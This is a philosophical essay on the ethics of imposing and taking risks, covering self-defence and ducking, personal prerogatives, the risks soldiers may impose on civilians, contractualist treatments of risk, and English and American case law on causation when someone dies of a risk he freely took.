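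The doctrine of double effect suggests a different explanation. If the man behind the woman vanished, stepping aside would still save her. Pulling him in front of her saves her only because he is there to stop the bullet. Warren Quinn would say that she involves him in order to profit from his presence. But the doctrine doesn't explain every case. Suppose she could tilt a metal tray so that the bullet bounces off it and kills someone standing to one side. That person's presence doesn't help her, yet tilting the tray seems harder to justify than stepping aside. In a 1991 paper on self-defence, Thomson held that people may not save themselves by deflecting a threat onto a bystander.

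A third possibility is that the difference lies in people's rights over their own bodies. The woman may move her own body, and the man behind her has no right to have her stand still for his benefit. If she grabs him, she violates his right not to be grabbed, much as pushing a man off a footbridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt. This explanation has trouble with a woman who runs behind the man and crouches there, using him as a shield without touching him. Defenders of double effect can explain why this seems wrong, whereas a theory of rights has to add a right not to be used as cover.

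None of these explanations gives the expected answer in every case, and the best account probably combines them. The woman may withdraw a protection she was free to withhold, but she may not direct the bullet at someone or use anyone to stop it. This distinction also fits ordinary precautions. A householder can buy a good lock without wronging his neighbour, even though it makes a burglar a little more likely to try the house next door. It would be wrong, however, for him to swap the numbers on their doors after hearing that a killer was looking for him.

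### Counting oneself M times

If stepping aside is a way of declining to help, it matters how many people are standing behind the woman. She may let the bullet go on to one person, and perhaps to five, but it isn't obvious that she may let it set off a bomb under a crowded stadium. Samuel Scheffler offered a way of drawing the line in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He argued that each person has a personal prerogative, a permission to give his own interests more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. In a simplified form, if G is what others would gain from a person's help and C is what it would cost him, he may decline to help if and only if

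G ≤ M × C

where M is the number of times over that he may count his own interests. Scheffler didn't give M a value. If M is 1, a person must help whenever others would gain more than he would lose, as he must under self/other utilitarianism. If M is 5 or more, the bystander on the third track needn't die for the five.

The rescuer's swim offers the stranger an expected gain of 500,000 and exposes the rescuer to an expected loss of 1,000, so he may stay on the beach only if M is at least 500. But if M is 500, the woman in the queue may step aside even if 500 people will die. Many people would want the rescuer to go in but would hesitate to say that anyone must die for 500 strangers, and no single value of M explains both opinions. Perhaps people are allowed to give a loss as final as death more weight than the arithmetic of small risks would suggest.

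Shelly Kagan raised a more serious objection in 1984. Scheffler's reason for the prerogative is that people naturally care about their own lives and projects out of proportion to their impartial value. That reason applies equally when someone can benefit by harming others and when he can avoid a loss by not helping them. If H is the harm to others and B is his own benefit, the same permission would let him cause the harm whenever H ≤ M × B. Kagan's example is killing a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. If a person needn't spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life, it seems he may also kill for $10,000.

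The objection applies to risks as well as to murders. The driver who is late for dinner gains 1 unit by taking the blind corner too fast, and the pedestrian's expected loss is 1,000. If M is 500, the driver must slow down, but he would be allowed to speed if he gained 2 units by it. He would also be allowed to kill someone outright for a benefit of 2,000, which is what the climber gets from two hundred days' climbing.

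"Prerogatives Without Restrictions", a 1992 paper by Scheffler, discusses one reply, which is that the prerogative could cover only harms that a person allows, not harms that he does. A person could then keep his $10,000 but couldn't kill his uncle for it. This gives the right answer, but only by relying on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Scheffler had argued in his book that nobody had found a good reason for special restrictions on doing harm. Thomson relied on the same difference in 2008 but admitted, in a passage that Mahon quotes, that she knew of "no thoroughly convincing account of its source". The narrower prerogative also only stops people from doing harm for their own sake. It would still let the bystander push the heavy man off the footbridge, since that does the most good.

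Another option is to use a smaller multiplier for doing harm, but this only helps if we already know which acts count as doing harm. If the multiplier is 1 or more, the woman in the queue may use the man behind her as a shield, since her life is worth as much as his. If it is less than 1, she may not use him as a shield, but she may not step aside either if stepping aside counts as doing harm.

Lazar's idea that people own their interests is more promising. Someone who declines to help keeps his own time, money or safety, whereas someone who kills his uncle for an inheritance takes a life that doesn't belong to him. Kagan's objection assumes that the prerogative rests only on how much people care about their own lives, but a person may care intensely about his inheritance without having any say over whether his uncle lives. Lazar's idea also gives the right verdict on ducking, since the woman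 has a right to move her own body but not the man's, though it doesn't determine what M is.

Some philosophers accept that the prerogative permits a few harms. Jonathan Quong uses it to explain why a person may sometimes kill someone who innocently threatens his life, such as a man blown off a cliff by the wind who is about to land on him. If the two are morally in the same position, the person on the ground may perhaps prefer himself. Wrongdoers have even less protection. *Rescue and Necessity* discusses one of Quong's cases, in which Albert is wrongfully attacking Betty and will drown unless she jumps into an alcove at some sacrifice to herself. Quong compares this with a case in which she can avoid harming Albert only by making the same sacrifice. He doesn't think she has to accept a greater sacrifice in the second case than in the first. The uncle isn't attacking or falling on anyone,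 so neither argument helps the nephew.

Kagan himself concluded instead that nobody had given a good defence of the permission to put oneself first, even when one is only declining to help, and that morality may be as demanding as its critics fear. The fact that few people can live by such a morality doesn't show that the view is false.

### Soldiers and civilians

In war, soldiers can often make themselves safer by making civilians less safe. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must try to prevent civilian deaths, as well as not intend them, and must accept added danger to themselves in doing so. One of his examples comes from Frank Richards, a British soldier who described clearing cellars in a French village during the First World War. The safest method was to throw bombs in first and look afterwards. Because there were civilians in some of the cellars,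 Richards and another man shouted down first, which gave any German soldier hiding there a chance to shoot before they threw a bomb. At one cellar they had nearly given up waiting for an answer when a young woman came up the steps.

Walzer thought the men were right to take this risk and would have done wrong if they hadn't. But he thought soldiers needn't accept so much danger that the operation would almost certainly fail, or would involve losses too heavy for their side to repeat it.

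If Richards had thrown the bomb without shouting, he would have killed the woman, not merely failed to help her. The permission that lets the rescuer stay on the beach therefore wouldn't cover him unless it also allowed people to harm others for their own safety, which Kagan thought nobody could accept. Nor would he have been like someone who ducks, because the bomb was his own. His best defence would be that her death was a side effect of a legitimate attack, but that defence requires reasonable care, which seems to include shouting.

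The philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin took a different view in "Military Ethics of Fighting Terror" (2005). They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that his state needs a good reason to endanger him. They thought a state at war with terrorists should protect its own civilians first and its soldiers next, ahead of foreign civilians who live near the terrorists in territory the state doesn't effectively control. The state should still try to avoid harming those civilians, but it need not put its soldiers at greater risk to do so.

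Kasher and Yadlin are right that conscripts haven't volunteered. Thomson thought this sort of difference mattered in a 1976 trolley case that Mahon recounts. The five people on the main track are employees who have been warned of the danger and are paid more because of it, while the one on the side track is a convalescent having lunch there at the mayor's invitation. Thomson thought nobody may turn the trolley onto the convalescent. Professional soldiers are quite like the five employees, and a family in a cellar is quite like the convalescent. Conscripts fall somewhere in between. But if a conscript has a complaint about the danger he faces, it is against the state that called him up, and it is hard to see why a foreign family should suffer for it.

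The choice often belongs to a commander who isn't in danger himself. If he shells a village instead of sending in infantry, he is protecting his soldiers, so he can appeal to a special duty to the people under his command but not to a personal prerogative. Kamm has also considered whether a country may impose costs on enemy civilians that it wouldn't impose on its own. She notes that philosophers sometimes call such permissions a self/other asymmetry, though they let people do to others what they wouldn't do to themselves, which is the reverse of the asymmetry Stocker and Slote described.

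Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied to Kasher and Yadlin in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009. They argued that the rules of war depend on the difference between people who fight and people who don't, whatever their nationality. They imagined that the Lebanese group Hezbollah had captured Manara, a kibbutz near Israel's northern border, and was holding it with civilians inside. In one version the civilians are Israelis, and in another they are villagers Hezbollah has brought from southern Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer thought the Israeli army should take the same care not to kill the civilians in both versions, and accept the same risks to its soldiers.

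Kasher and Yadlin answered that a state has duties to its own citizens that it doesn't have to anyone else. That would be a good reason for Israel to spend more on rescuing Israeli hostages than Lebanese ones, but a much weaker reason for it to be more willing to kill Lebanese people. Similarly, a father may feed his own child before a neighbour's, but he may not drive less carefully past the neighbour's child because his own is late for school.

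Margalit and Walzer's test is fair between the two groups of civilians, but it doesn't by itself determine how much risk soldiers must accept. It requires an army to treat foreign civilians as it would treat its own, so an army that was careless with the lives of hostages from its own country could pass by being equally careless with the lives of foreign civilians.

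## When may one person impose a risk on another?

Ordinary activities can put other people at risk. A man making toast could start a fire that kills his neighbour, though Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, puts the chance of this at one in billions. If the neighbour has a right not to be exposed to any risk of death, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then the man may not make toast. The same reasoning would forbid almost everything else he could do, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Even going to sleep carries some risk to others, as Morgan-Knapp (2015) observes in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, because a telemarketer who gets no answer might go home early and be struck by lightning.

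### Toast and Russian roulette

Another of Smith's examples makes it hard to accept the simplest solution, that people have a right against harm but no right against risk. A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head while B is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. A has imposed a "pure" risk, one that causes neither injury nor fear. Yet if B did find out, he would surely think that A had violated his rights. A bystander could have used force to stop A, the state could punish A, and A's enjoyment of the act would not justify it.

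Judith Thomson discussed the opposite kind of case in "Imposing Risks" (1983). She imagined accidentally causing her neighbour's death by turning on her stove. She thought she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. This sounds contradictory, since she caused the death by turning on the stove. One way to avoid the contradiction is to say that only actual results matter, so turning on the stove was wrong. McCarthy, in "Rights, Explanation, and Risks" (1997), reports that Thomson didn't endorse this view but found it very hard to see what is wrong with it.

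This view seems wrongly to clear A, because his gun didn't go off. It also doesn't help someone decide whether to turn on a stove. According to a review of his book in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek similarly argues against Thomson that moral rules are supposed to guide people's actions, so they have to allow for what people can't know, though they can demand reasonable care in finding out. Oberdiek also argues that imposing a risk on someone damages that person's autonomy even if no harm results. But B was asleep, and it isn't clear what the risk made him less free to do.

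McCarthy accepts the right that seems to lead to paralysis, a right against every risk of harm, however small, but he thinks that others may sometimes infringe it. Suppose you suddenly need a drug to save your life, and the only supply belongs to a neighbour who has plenty and is away on holiday. You may take what you need, but you owe him compensation because the drug was his. In general, McCarthy holds that a person may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. He measures the burden of a risk by the expected harm.

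On this view, the risk from making toast needs very little justification. Wanting a hot dinner doesn't justify speeding, though getting an injured person to hospital may. McCarthy thinks people should normally ask permission before infringing a right, but he excuses them when asking would be too much trouble, as it would be for the man making toast to ask everyone on his street.

It still seems strange that anyone who makes toast infringes his neighbours' rights. Smith shares the worry that this weakens rights, because wanting toast isn't the sort of reason that should outweigh one. The obvious alternative, a right only against high risks, say those above 1 in 500,000, would leave out some risks that people may not impose. If A picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and aims at B, the chance of killing B is 1 in 600,000, but A still may not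 pull the trigger.

McCarthy objects to a threshold for a different reason. A man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour will face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people will each face a 1 in a million risk of death. If the threshold lies between these two risks, using the pond infringes the neighbour's rights, but using the river infringes no one's. Yet the expected number of deaths from using the river is one, which is 100,000 times the expected number from using the pond.

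But if every risk infringes a right, why may someone go for a Sunday drive that exposes Jones to a 1 in a million risk of death, but not play Russian roulette on him with a million-chambered gun, even if they would enjoy both equally? McCarthy suggests the difference is that the gunman intends to impose the risk, while the driver only foresees it. Smith replies with two cases. In the first, A's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he will play roulette on B with the 100,000 revolvers. A only wants the toast, but this is hardly better than playing for fun. In the second, A doesn't want toast and turns on his toaster purely to expose B to a tiny risk of fire. This is nasty, but if B broke A's fingers to stop him, we would side with A.

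Smith proposes that the less special explanation an outcome would need if it happened, the higher its risk. He calls this the normic account. If B died in a toaster fire, people would ask whether the wiring was faulty and why nobody raised the alarm. His death in a game of Russian roulette would need no such explanation, however many empty revolvers there had been, because one revolver had to be loaded. Likewise, no particular set of winning lottery numbers needs a special explanation, though each is extremely unlikely. Smith's solution is that people have a right against risks that are high in this sense. The driver who is late for dinner would infringe this right, because no special explanation is needed when a car takes a blind corner too fast and hits a pedestrian.

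This fits ordinary opinion about single acts very well. It is less helpful about decisions that cover many acts, such as a regulator's decision to approve a toaster for a whole country. With millions of toasters in daily use, it would be surprising if nobody ever died. Smith holds that if it would be normal for someone in a group to be harmed, it must be normal for some particular member to be harmed, and for any member if they are all in the same position. The regulator would then infringe everyone's rights, and the problem of paralysis would return. Smith could answer that each fire would still need its own explanation, but then the regulator would infringe nobody's rights by approving a toaster that was bound to kill hundreds of people.

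### Ten million headaches

Regulators could instead ignore rights and add up the benefits and harms. In 1981 President Reagan ordered American federal agencies to choose regulations that maximize the net benefit to society, and Morgan-Knapp notes that Presidents Clinton and Obama reaffirmed the approach. Since agencies rarely know the results in advance, they are supposed to use expected benefits.

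The standard objection is that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people some slight discomfort. If a death again counts as −1,000,000 and a headache as −1, killing Bob to prevent ten million headaches produces a net gain of 9,000,000. Almost everyone thinks killing him would be monstrous. If Bob lives, the worst that happens to anyone is one headache. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's observation that when two people in a room both have toothache, nobody there feels twice the pain.

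But people accept the same totals when the death comes about differently. Suppose each of the ten million drives to a shop for aspirin, and each trip has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing the driver. On average, one of them will die and the rest will cure their headaches. Each accepts an expected loss of 0.1 to gain 1, which seems sensible. So the totals can't be what makes killing Bob wrong. Bob would die to cure other people's headaches, whereas each driver takes a small risk to cure his own.

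Most of the risks people impose on each other fall between these cases. Contractualism holds that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thinks that this view is in some ways well placed to explain such risks. It can be reasonable to accept a risk of a harm that would be unacceptable to inflict directly. But it is difficult to say what "directly" means, especially since it is hard to show that intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it. One principle he considers, Aim Consistency, gives moral weight to the aims an action is consistent with, whatever the agent intends.

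This principle seems to handle Smith's cases well. Someone who was anxious to keep B alive could check the wiring and then make toast, so there is nothing wrong with making toast even if A does it out of malice. But the same person couldn't check the chamber and then play Russian roulette on B, because the game depends on not checking. The principle is less clear about how anxious this person has to be. Someone who cared only about the safety of pedestrians would never drive to dinner.

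### A million children

T. M. Scanlon gave contractualism its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only because of what it would do to someone in their own position, so the ten million can't add their objections together. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle because of the burden it puts on you if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. Bob's objection to dying is far stronger than anyone's objection to a headache, so it would be wrong to kill him.

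Objections are harder to compare when nobody knows who will be hurt. Ex post contractualists compare the harms people can be expected to suffer in the end, and count each at full strength. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects beforehand, so they discount each harm by its improbability. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view using a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive a vaccine, and only one kind of vaccine can be produced. Rüger compares three vaccines, counting a healthy life as 10, life with one paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0.

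| Vaccine | What happens | Each child's prospect beforehand | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, with one leg paralysed | 8 | 8,000,000 |
| 2 | Each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | 9.99 | 9,990,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 children, whose names are known, die; the rest are unharmed | 0 for those 1,000, 10 for the others | 9,990,000 |

A utilitarian ranks vaccines 2 and 3 equally and prefers either to vaccine 1. An ex post contractualist must choose vaccine 1, because a child who dies loses more than a child who loses the use of a leg. Nobody knows who would die from vaccine 2, but that makes no difference to the ex post contractualist, since it is practically certain that somebody would. An ex ante contractualist prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, because vaccine 2 gives every child a better prospect. But she prefers vaccine 1 to vaccine 3, because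 the 1,000 known children would each lose 8 if they got vaccine 3 instead of vaccine 1, while each of the others would gain only 2.

Frick supports the ex ante view by considering one child at a time. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes this argument using a child called Clara. If only Clara had the virus, it would make sense for her to choose vaccine 2, and she would have no reason to complain if she were unlucky. Each of the million children is in Clara's position, and it would be odd if what is best for each were wrong for all. The ex ante view in effect treats a risk imposed on a million people as a million separate gambles, each of which a sensible person would take for himself.

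The two views disagree even more sharply if vaccine 3 fails for exactly one child in the million, who will die, and nobody can find out which. Each child's prospect is then 9.99999, so an ex ante contractualist will choose vaccine 3. An ex post contractualist will choose vaccine 1 and leave a million children on crutches to save one life, which is very hard to accept. But if a test then reveals that the child is Clara, the ex ante contractualist must choose vaccine 1 as well. Yet the test changes neither how bad death would be for Clara nor how much the other children's legs are worth to them.

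Rüger argues that knowing who the victim is shouldn't matter this much. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the heavy ones, which will crack and leave the people inside slightly but permanently disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque and you can't tell who is in which, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

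Rüger objects that the ex ante view here sacrifices one person to spare others a minor harm, which is what contractualists wanted to avoid. The verdict also depends on the number of hostages, since with 20 instead of 26, the view would spare the person in the ordinary box. The example supports Fried's argument in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015) that many of the principles contractualists propose amount to aggregation. She thinks the others would rule out all action if they applied to everyday risks. Still, Rüger accepts that all 26 hostages would want the villain to shoot at the ordinary box if they cared only about themselves. It would be odd to refuse them out of concern for whichever of them is in it.

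The ex ante view is less plausible when protecting a group would harm someone outside it. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau imagined a hundred labourers about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, which is certain to injure one of them unless it is removed. Only you can remove it, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as that injury. Each labourer has a 1 in 100 chance of being injured, so each one's expected loss is a tenth of yours. The ex ante view therefore permits you to stay at home, although you know that someone will be badly hurt if you do.

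Scanlon at first rejected the ex ante view because it seemed to allow a rule for picking a few people at random and forcing them into painful, dangerous medical experiments. Before the draw, everyone might expect to gain from the rule. An ex ante contractualist can reply that the researchers must also justify what they do after the draw, when they know who the subject will be and that his prospects are terrible. Scanlon has since changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's paper.

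Frick accepts that prospects aren't the only thing that matters. Suppose a mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped underground, or spend the money on safety work that will cut each future miner's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 future miners, the work can be expected to save two lives, but Frick would rescue Jones, because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much as Jones does. With 1,000 miners, it can be expected to save 20, and Frick thinks that at some number like that the company should let Jones die. Rüger reports that Frick concedes contractualism can't explain this without other principles.

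Several proposals try to improve on both views. Suikkanen would let people object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they live under. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer proposes discounting harms only for objective chance, not for ignorance. That should protect the person in the opaque box, since it is already settled who is inside. Rüger, however, doubts that objective chances exist.

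Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, imagines having to choose between firing at someone with a six-chambered revolver that holds one bullet and destroying a box that has a 1 in 6 chance of containing someone. Zameska thinks an ex post contractualist must destroy the box, because the person facing the gun definitely exists and is owed a justification, while the box may contain nobody who is owed one. This is a strange reason to destroy the box, since both choices are equally likely to kill someone.

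### The farmer under the flight path

In Endörfer's version of an example from Rahul Kumar, Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. A piece of a passing aircraft falls on him and he loses an arm. Each person under a flight path has a 1 in a million lifetime risk of such an injury, and ten million people live under one, so we should expect about ten injuries. Losing an arm is much worse than missing a holiday, so it seems an ex post contractualist must ban flying. An ex ante contractualist can allow it, because a 1 in a million chance of losing an arm is a smaller burden than giving up air travel.

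Kumar thinks that the rules for aviation must also require due care and give anyone who is hurt a claim to compensation. Endörfer argues that an ex ante contractualist can't explain why. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. The airlines could promise to pay him that sum if debris hits him, or they could give him 50 cents now and nothing later. In advance, both offers are worth 50 cents, so a dollar now would be better than the promise. Endörfer rightly says it would be callous for the airlines to then tell Jeb, as he lies injured in his field, that they have already paid him.

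Jeb might dislike risk and prefer the promise even to a dollar. Endörfer answers that a normal person would take the cash if the sum were large enough, such as $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten victims would cost $5 million. Endörfer says that contractualists can't add up different people's costs, and that each contributor's share may be small. But if a hundred million passengers shared the cost, each would pay $1,000, compared with five cents for compensating only the victims. The objection works better if most people would settle for a few dollars.

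Another reply is that everyone has a duty to help an injured man, whatever he accepted beforehand. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty only covers taking Jeb to hospital, the ex ante view is still callous. If it covers $500,000 worth of help, nobody will end up much worse off because of flying, so an ex post contractualist can allow it too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

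The 50 cents is insulting partly because Jeb can't do anything useful with it. If he could have bought $500,000 of insurance with it but had spent it on sweets, he would have much less reason to complain. Compensation also helps the ex post view less when the risk is of death. Robert Nozick defines full compensation as leaving a person no worse off than he would otherwise have been, and no payment can do that for someone who has died. Promising to pay victims may therefore justify activities that cause people to lose their arms without justifying those that kill people, such as driving.

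### Sharing, benefiting and refusing

Sharing a risk does not by itself entitle someone to impose it on another person. A driver who endangers a pedestrian because he is late for dinner could die in the same crash. That gives him a good reason to be careful, and nobody can accuse him of valuing his own life above other people's. But the pedestrian still faces a risk that she didn't choose and gains nothing from. Similarly, a man who has just played Russian roulette on himself may not then play it on his neighbour at the same odds.

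Mutual benefit matters more. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, each person's careful driving exposes each of the others to a 1 in a billion risk of death every year. Everyone then faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, and about ten people die each year. If being able to drive for a year counts as +300 on the same scale, each person can expect to lose 100 and gain 300, so driving is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will die. The driver who is late for dinner imposes far more than his share of the risk. At one corner he exposes the pedestrian to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, as much as she would face from the rest of the town in ten years.

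Morgan-Knapp argues that when everyone can expect to gain, contractualists have no reason to disagree with people who simply add up benefits. He imagines industrial pollution that gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of a fatal cancer. About two of them will die, but if the industry's benefit to each person outweighs the risk, none can reasonably object in advance. The two views differ when some people can expect to lose. Morgan-Knapp suspects that he would lose from gas drilling near his home, because he would bear some of the danger and get none of the money.

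A rule that forbade any activity from which somebody could expect to lose would ban nearly all industry. Morgan-Knapp himself would be worse off if such a rule stopped all large-scale energy extraction. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore proposes judging whole practices of risk-taking. He thinks exposing a person to a risk is acceptable as part of a "persistently justice-seeking" practice that works to her advantage and whose benefits she uses, provided she also has as much say over the risk as is feasible. Morgan-Knapp objects that this is vague about how much justice-seeking is enough. Hansson's proposal does suggest a better answer to Jeb than 50 cents if Jeb has benefited from medicines that came by air, but otherwise it does not weaken his complaint.

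A person may refuse a risk even when it is good for him, so a doctor may not secretly inoculate an unwilling patient. In small everyday matters, mutual benefit can replace consent, because drivers can't ask everyone in town for permission before each trip. The children with the virus are too young to decide, so someone else has to choose in their interest, but the doctor's patient is an adult who can be asked.

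A person's acceptance therefore makes a risk from someone else morally like a risk he runs himself. Suppose the 26 hostages can talk, and all of them ask you to let the villain shoot at the ordinary box. Each has then chosen a 1 in 26 chance of death over a near certainty of disfigurement, and whoever dies has a complaint against the villain but not against you. If one hostage, Carl, refuses, the others can't accept the risk for him, and you have to weigh his objection against theirs.

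A chance to refuse is little use to someone who doesn't know about the danger or can't afford to avoid it. Jeb could have escaped the aircraft by selling his farm. Morgan-Knapp points out that poor and powerless communities often bear environmental hazards that benefit other people, and many of their members could leave only by giving up their homes or jobs. Staying doesn't show that they accept the risk. A pilot who buys a house under the flight path because it is cheap is in a different position, since he knows about the danger and could live elsewhere.

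Two climbers roped together impose a risk on each other, because if one slips, he may pull the other off the rock. But they share both the danger and the pleasure, and either was free not to climb, so their position is morally very close to that of a person climbing alone.

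## Who is responsible when someone dies of a risk he freely took?

People who take risks often have help. A friend may lend a climber his rope, or a dealer may sell a man heroin. If the risk-taker dies, a court may have to decide whether the helper caused his death. In the everyday sense the helper did, if the risk-taker would have lived without his help. But courts don't hold people responsible for everything that would not have happened without them. In English criminal law, a free and informed choice by the victim normally breaks the "chain of causation" between the helper's act and the death, so only the victim counts as the cause.

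### The syringe

The leading case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 2007. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note in the *Journal of Criminal Law*, a man told Simon Kennedy that he wanted "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy warned him not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. The man injected himself, gave back the empty syringe, and soon stopped breathing. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2005, but the House of Lords overturned it, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts.

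The Lords had to decide when a person who supplies such a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user takes it freely and dies. They answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never" (quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R*, 2026). Lord Bingham explained that the criminal law generally assumes free will. It makes exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people who aren't fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake, but the prosecution didn't rely on any of these. He quoted the lawyer Glanville Williams's view that urging someone to act may make the act much more likely, but doesn't cause it in the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. Kennedy couldn't be an accomplice either, because the dead man had committed no crime for him to be an accomplice to.

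If Kennedy had pushed the plunger himself, he would probably have been guilty. In *R v Cato* (1976), two friends spent a night injecting each other with heroin, each mixing his own dose. One died, and the Court of Appeal upheld the other's conviction for manslaughter. The two cases seem to differ little morally, since both of the dead men wanted the drug and knew what it was. If anything, Cato looks better than Kennedy, because he ran the same risk as his friend. The best defence of the rule is that whoever acts last has the last chance to change his mind, but this difference, though real, is small when the person being injected could pull his arm away.

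A supplier can still become liable afterwards by failing to get help. In *R v Evans* (2009), a woman gave heroin to her 16-year-old half-sister, who injected herself. The woman saw that the girl was seriously ill but called no one, and the girl died. The Court of Appeal held that someone who helps create a danger to another person's life, and knows or ought to know about it, must take reasonable steps to save that person. The supply mattered because most people have no legal duty to rescue a stranger.

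### The man with the whisky

A recent English case depended on how much a person must know for his choice to count as informed. Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher, died in 2015 after taking whisky and a prescribed sedative. Benjamin Field had pretended to love him, and Farquhar had changed his will in Field's favour. The prosecution alleged that Field had killed him by giving him the whisky, the sedative or both, or by smothering him. The trial judge told the jury that if Field gave Farquhar whisky intending to kill him, they could find that this caused the death, unless Farquhar knew of the intention. The jury convicted Field of murder in 2019.

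The Court of Appeal at first upheld the conviction. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a companion has promised to help him if he gets into trouble, while secretly meaning to let him drown. In April 2026, a different panel of the same court disagreed and quashed the conviction. The swimmer relies on a false promise, so his swim is more dangerous than he thinks. But there was no evidence that Farquhar thought whisky was putting him in danger, or that he drank it because he expected Field to look after him. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal in December 2026. It held that a decision to drink isn't uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends the drink to kill.

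This seems right about whisky. Suppose a man buys the same bottle every week from either of two barmen, one of whom hopes he will drink himself to death. The malicious barman is a much worse person, but the customer knows just as much about the whisky in either bar. A hidden sedative would be different, because it would make the whisky more dangerous than the drinker realized. Field faces a retrial, and the Court of Appeal said the case for murder would be straightforward if the prosecution could prove that he gave Farquhar the sedative covertly, intending him to drink and die.

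English courts haven't always applied the principle so strictly. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a woman had thrown acid over her former boyfriend, who was so badly injured that he later asked doctors in Belgium to end his life. He and the doctors acted deliberately and with full knowledge, yet the Court of Appeal held that a jury could find that she had caused his death. Some academic lawyers think this can't be squared with *Kennedy*. Cherkassky had already complained in the *Journal of Criminal Law* that the courts applied causation inconsistently in *Kennedy* and two other cases. But the boyfriend's situation differed from that of a man who chooses to take heroin, because he was choosing between death and a condition that Wallace had forced on him. It would be very odd if someone could make another person's life unbearable and then escape responsibility because the victim freely decided to end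 it. The Court of Appeal noted in *Field* that prosecutors have recently brought homicide charges over suicides that followed long periods of domestic abuse.

### Three games of solitaire

One Sunday in October 1961, Stewart Britch was drinking wine in his room in Boston with his brother and two other men, James Marshall and James Atencio. After the brother left, the talk turned to Russian roulette. Marshall checked that the revolver held one cartridge, spun it, put it to his head and pulled the trigger. Atencio did the same. Britch went third and died. A jury convicted both survivors of manslaughter, and the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the verdicts in *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (Wilkins, 1963).

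The survivors argued, in effect, that each man had played alone and that Britch would have died whatever the others had done. Wilkins replied that a jury could find "a mutual encouragement in a joint enterprise". It didn't matter that only one man at a time could hold the gun, or that nobody had forced Britch to play. Even if Marshall and Atencio had no duty to stop him, they had a duty not to join in.

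The main difference between their case and Kennedy's is that Marshall and Atencio joined in. Kennedy supplied a syringe and then left the room, and there is no suggestion that the other man injected himself to keep up with him. Marshall and Atencio may have supplied nothing, since the jury could have found that the gun was Britch's and the game his idea. But they had both just taken their turns in front of Britch, and refusing his would have meant backing out of something they were doing together.

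But the two courts also disagreed about principle. Williams's remark about the kettle applies to encouragement, and the Lords' "never" leaves no obvious exception for people who encourage someone by joining in. If Britch wasn't too drunk to make a responsible choice, an English court that followed *Kennedy* might well have acquitted both men. Wilkins assumed that Britch's voluntary act would have defeated a civil claim by his estate, but he thought a prosecution was different because the state had its own interest in preventing Britch's death by the reckless conduct "of himself and others". That is close to Aquinas's argument that a suicide injures his community. Mill would not have accepted it as a reason to punish Britch if Britch had survived, but he might have hesitated over whether to punish the other two, because he found it hard to decide whether people should be free to encourage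 what others are free to do.

Wilkins also had to address drag racing, because courts in Pennsylvania and Georgia had recently cleared drivers whose opponents crashed and died. He answered that a race depends largely on skill, while Russian roulette depends on luck. This isn't very convincing, since a race requires an opponent and Russian roulette doesn't, so a rival driver seems to contribute more than a fellow player. A better answer would have been that a driver who crashes has usually made a mistake, whereas Britch did exactly what the game required.

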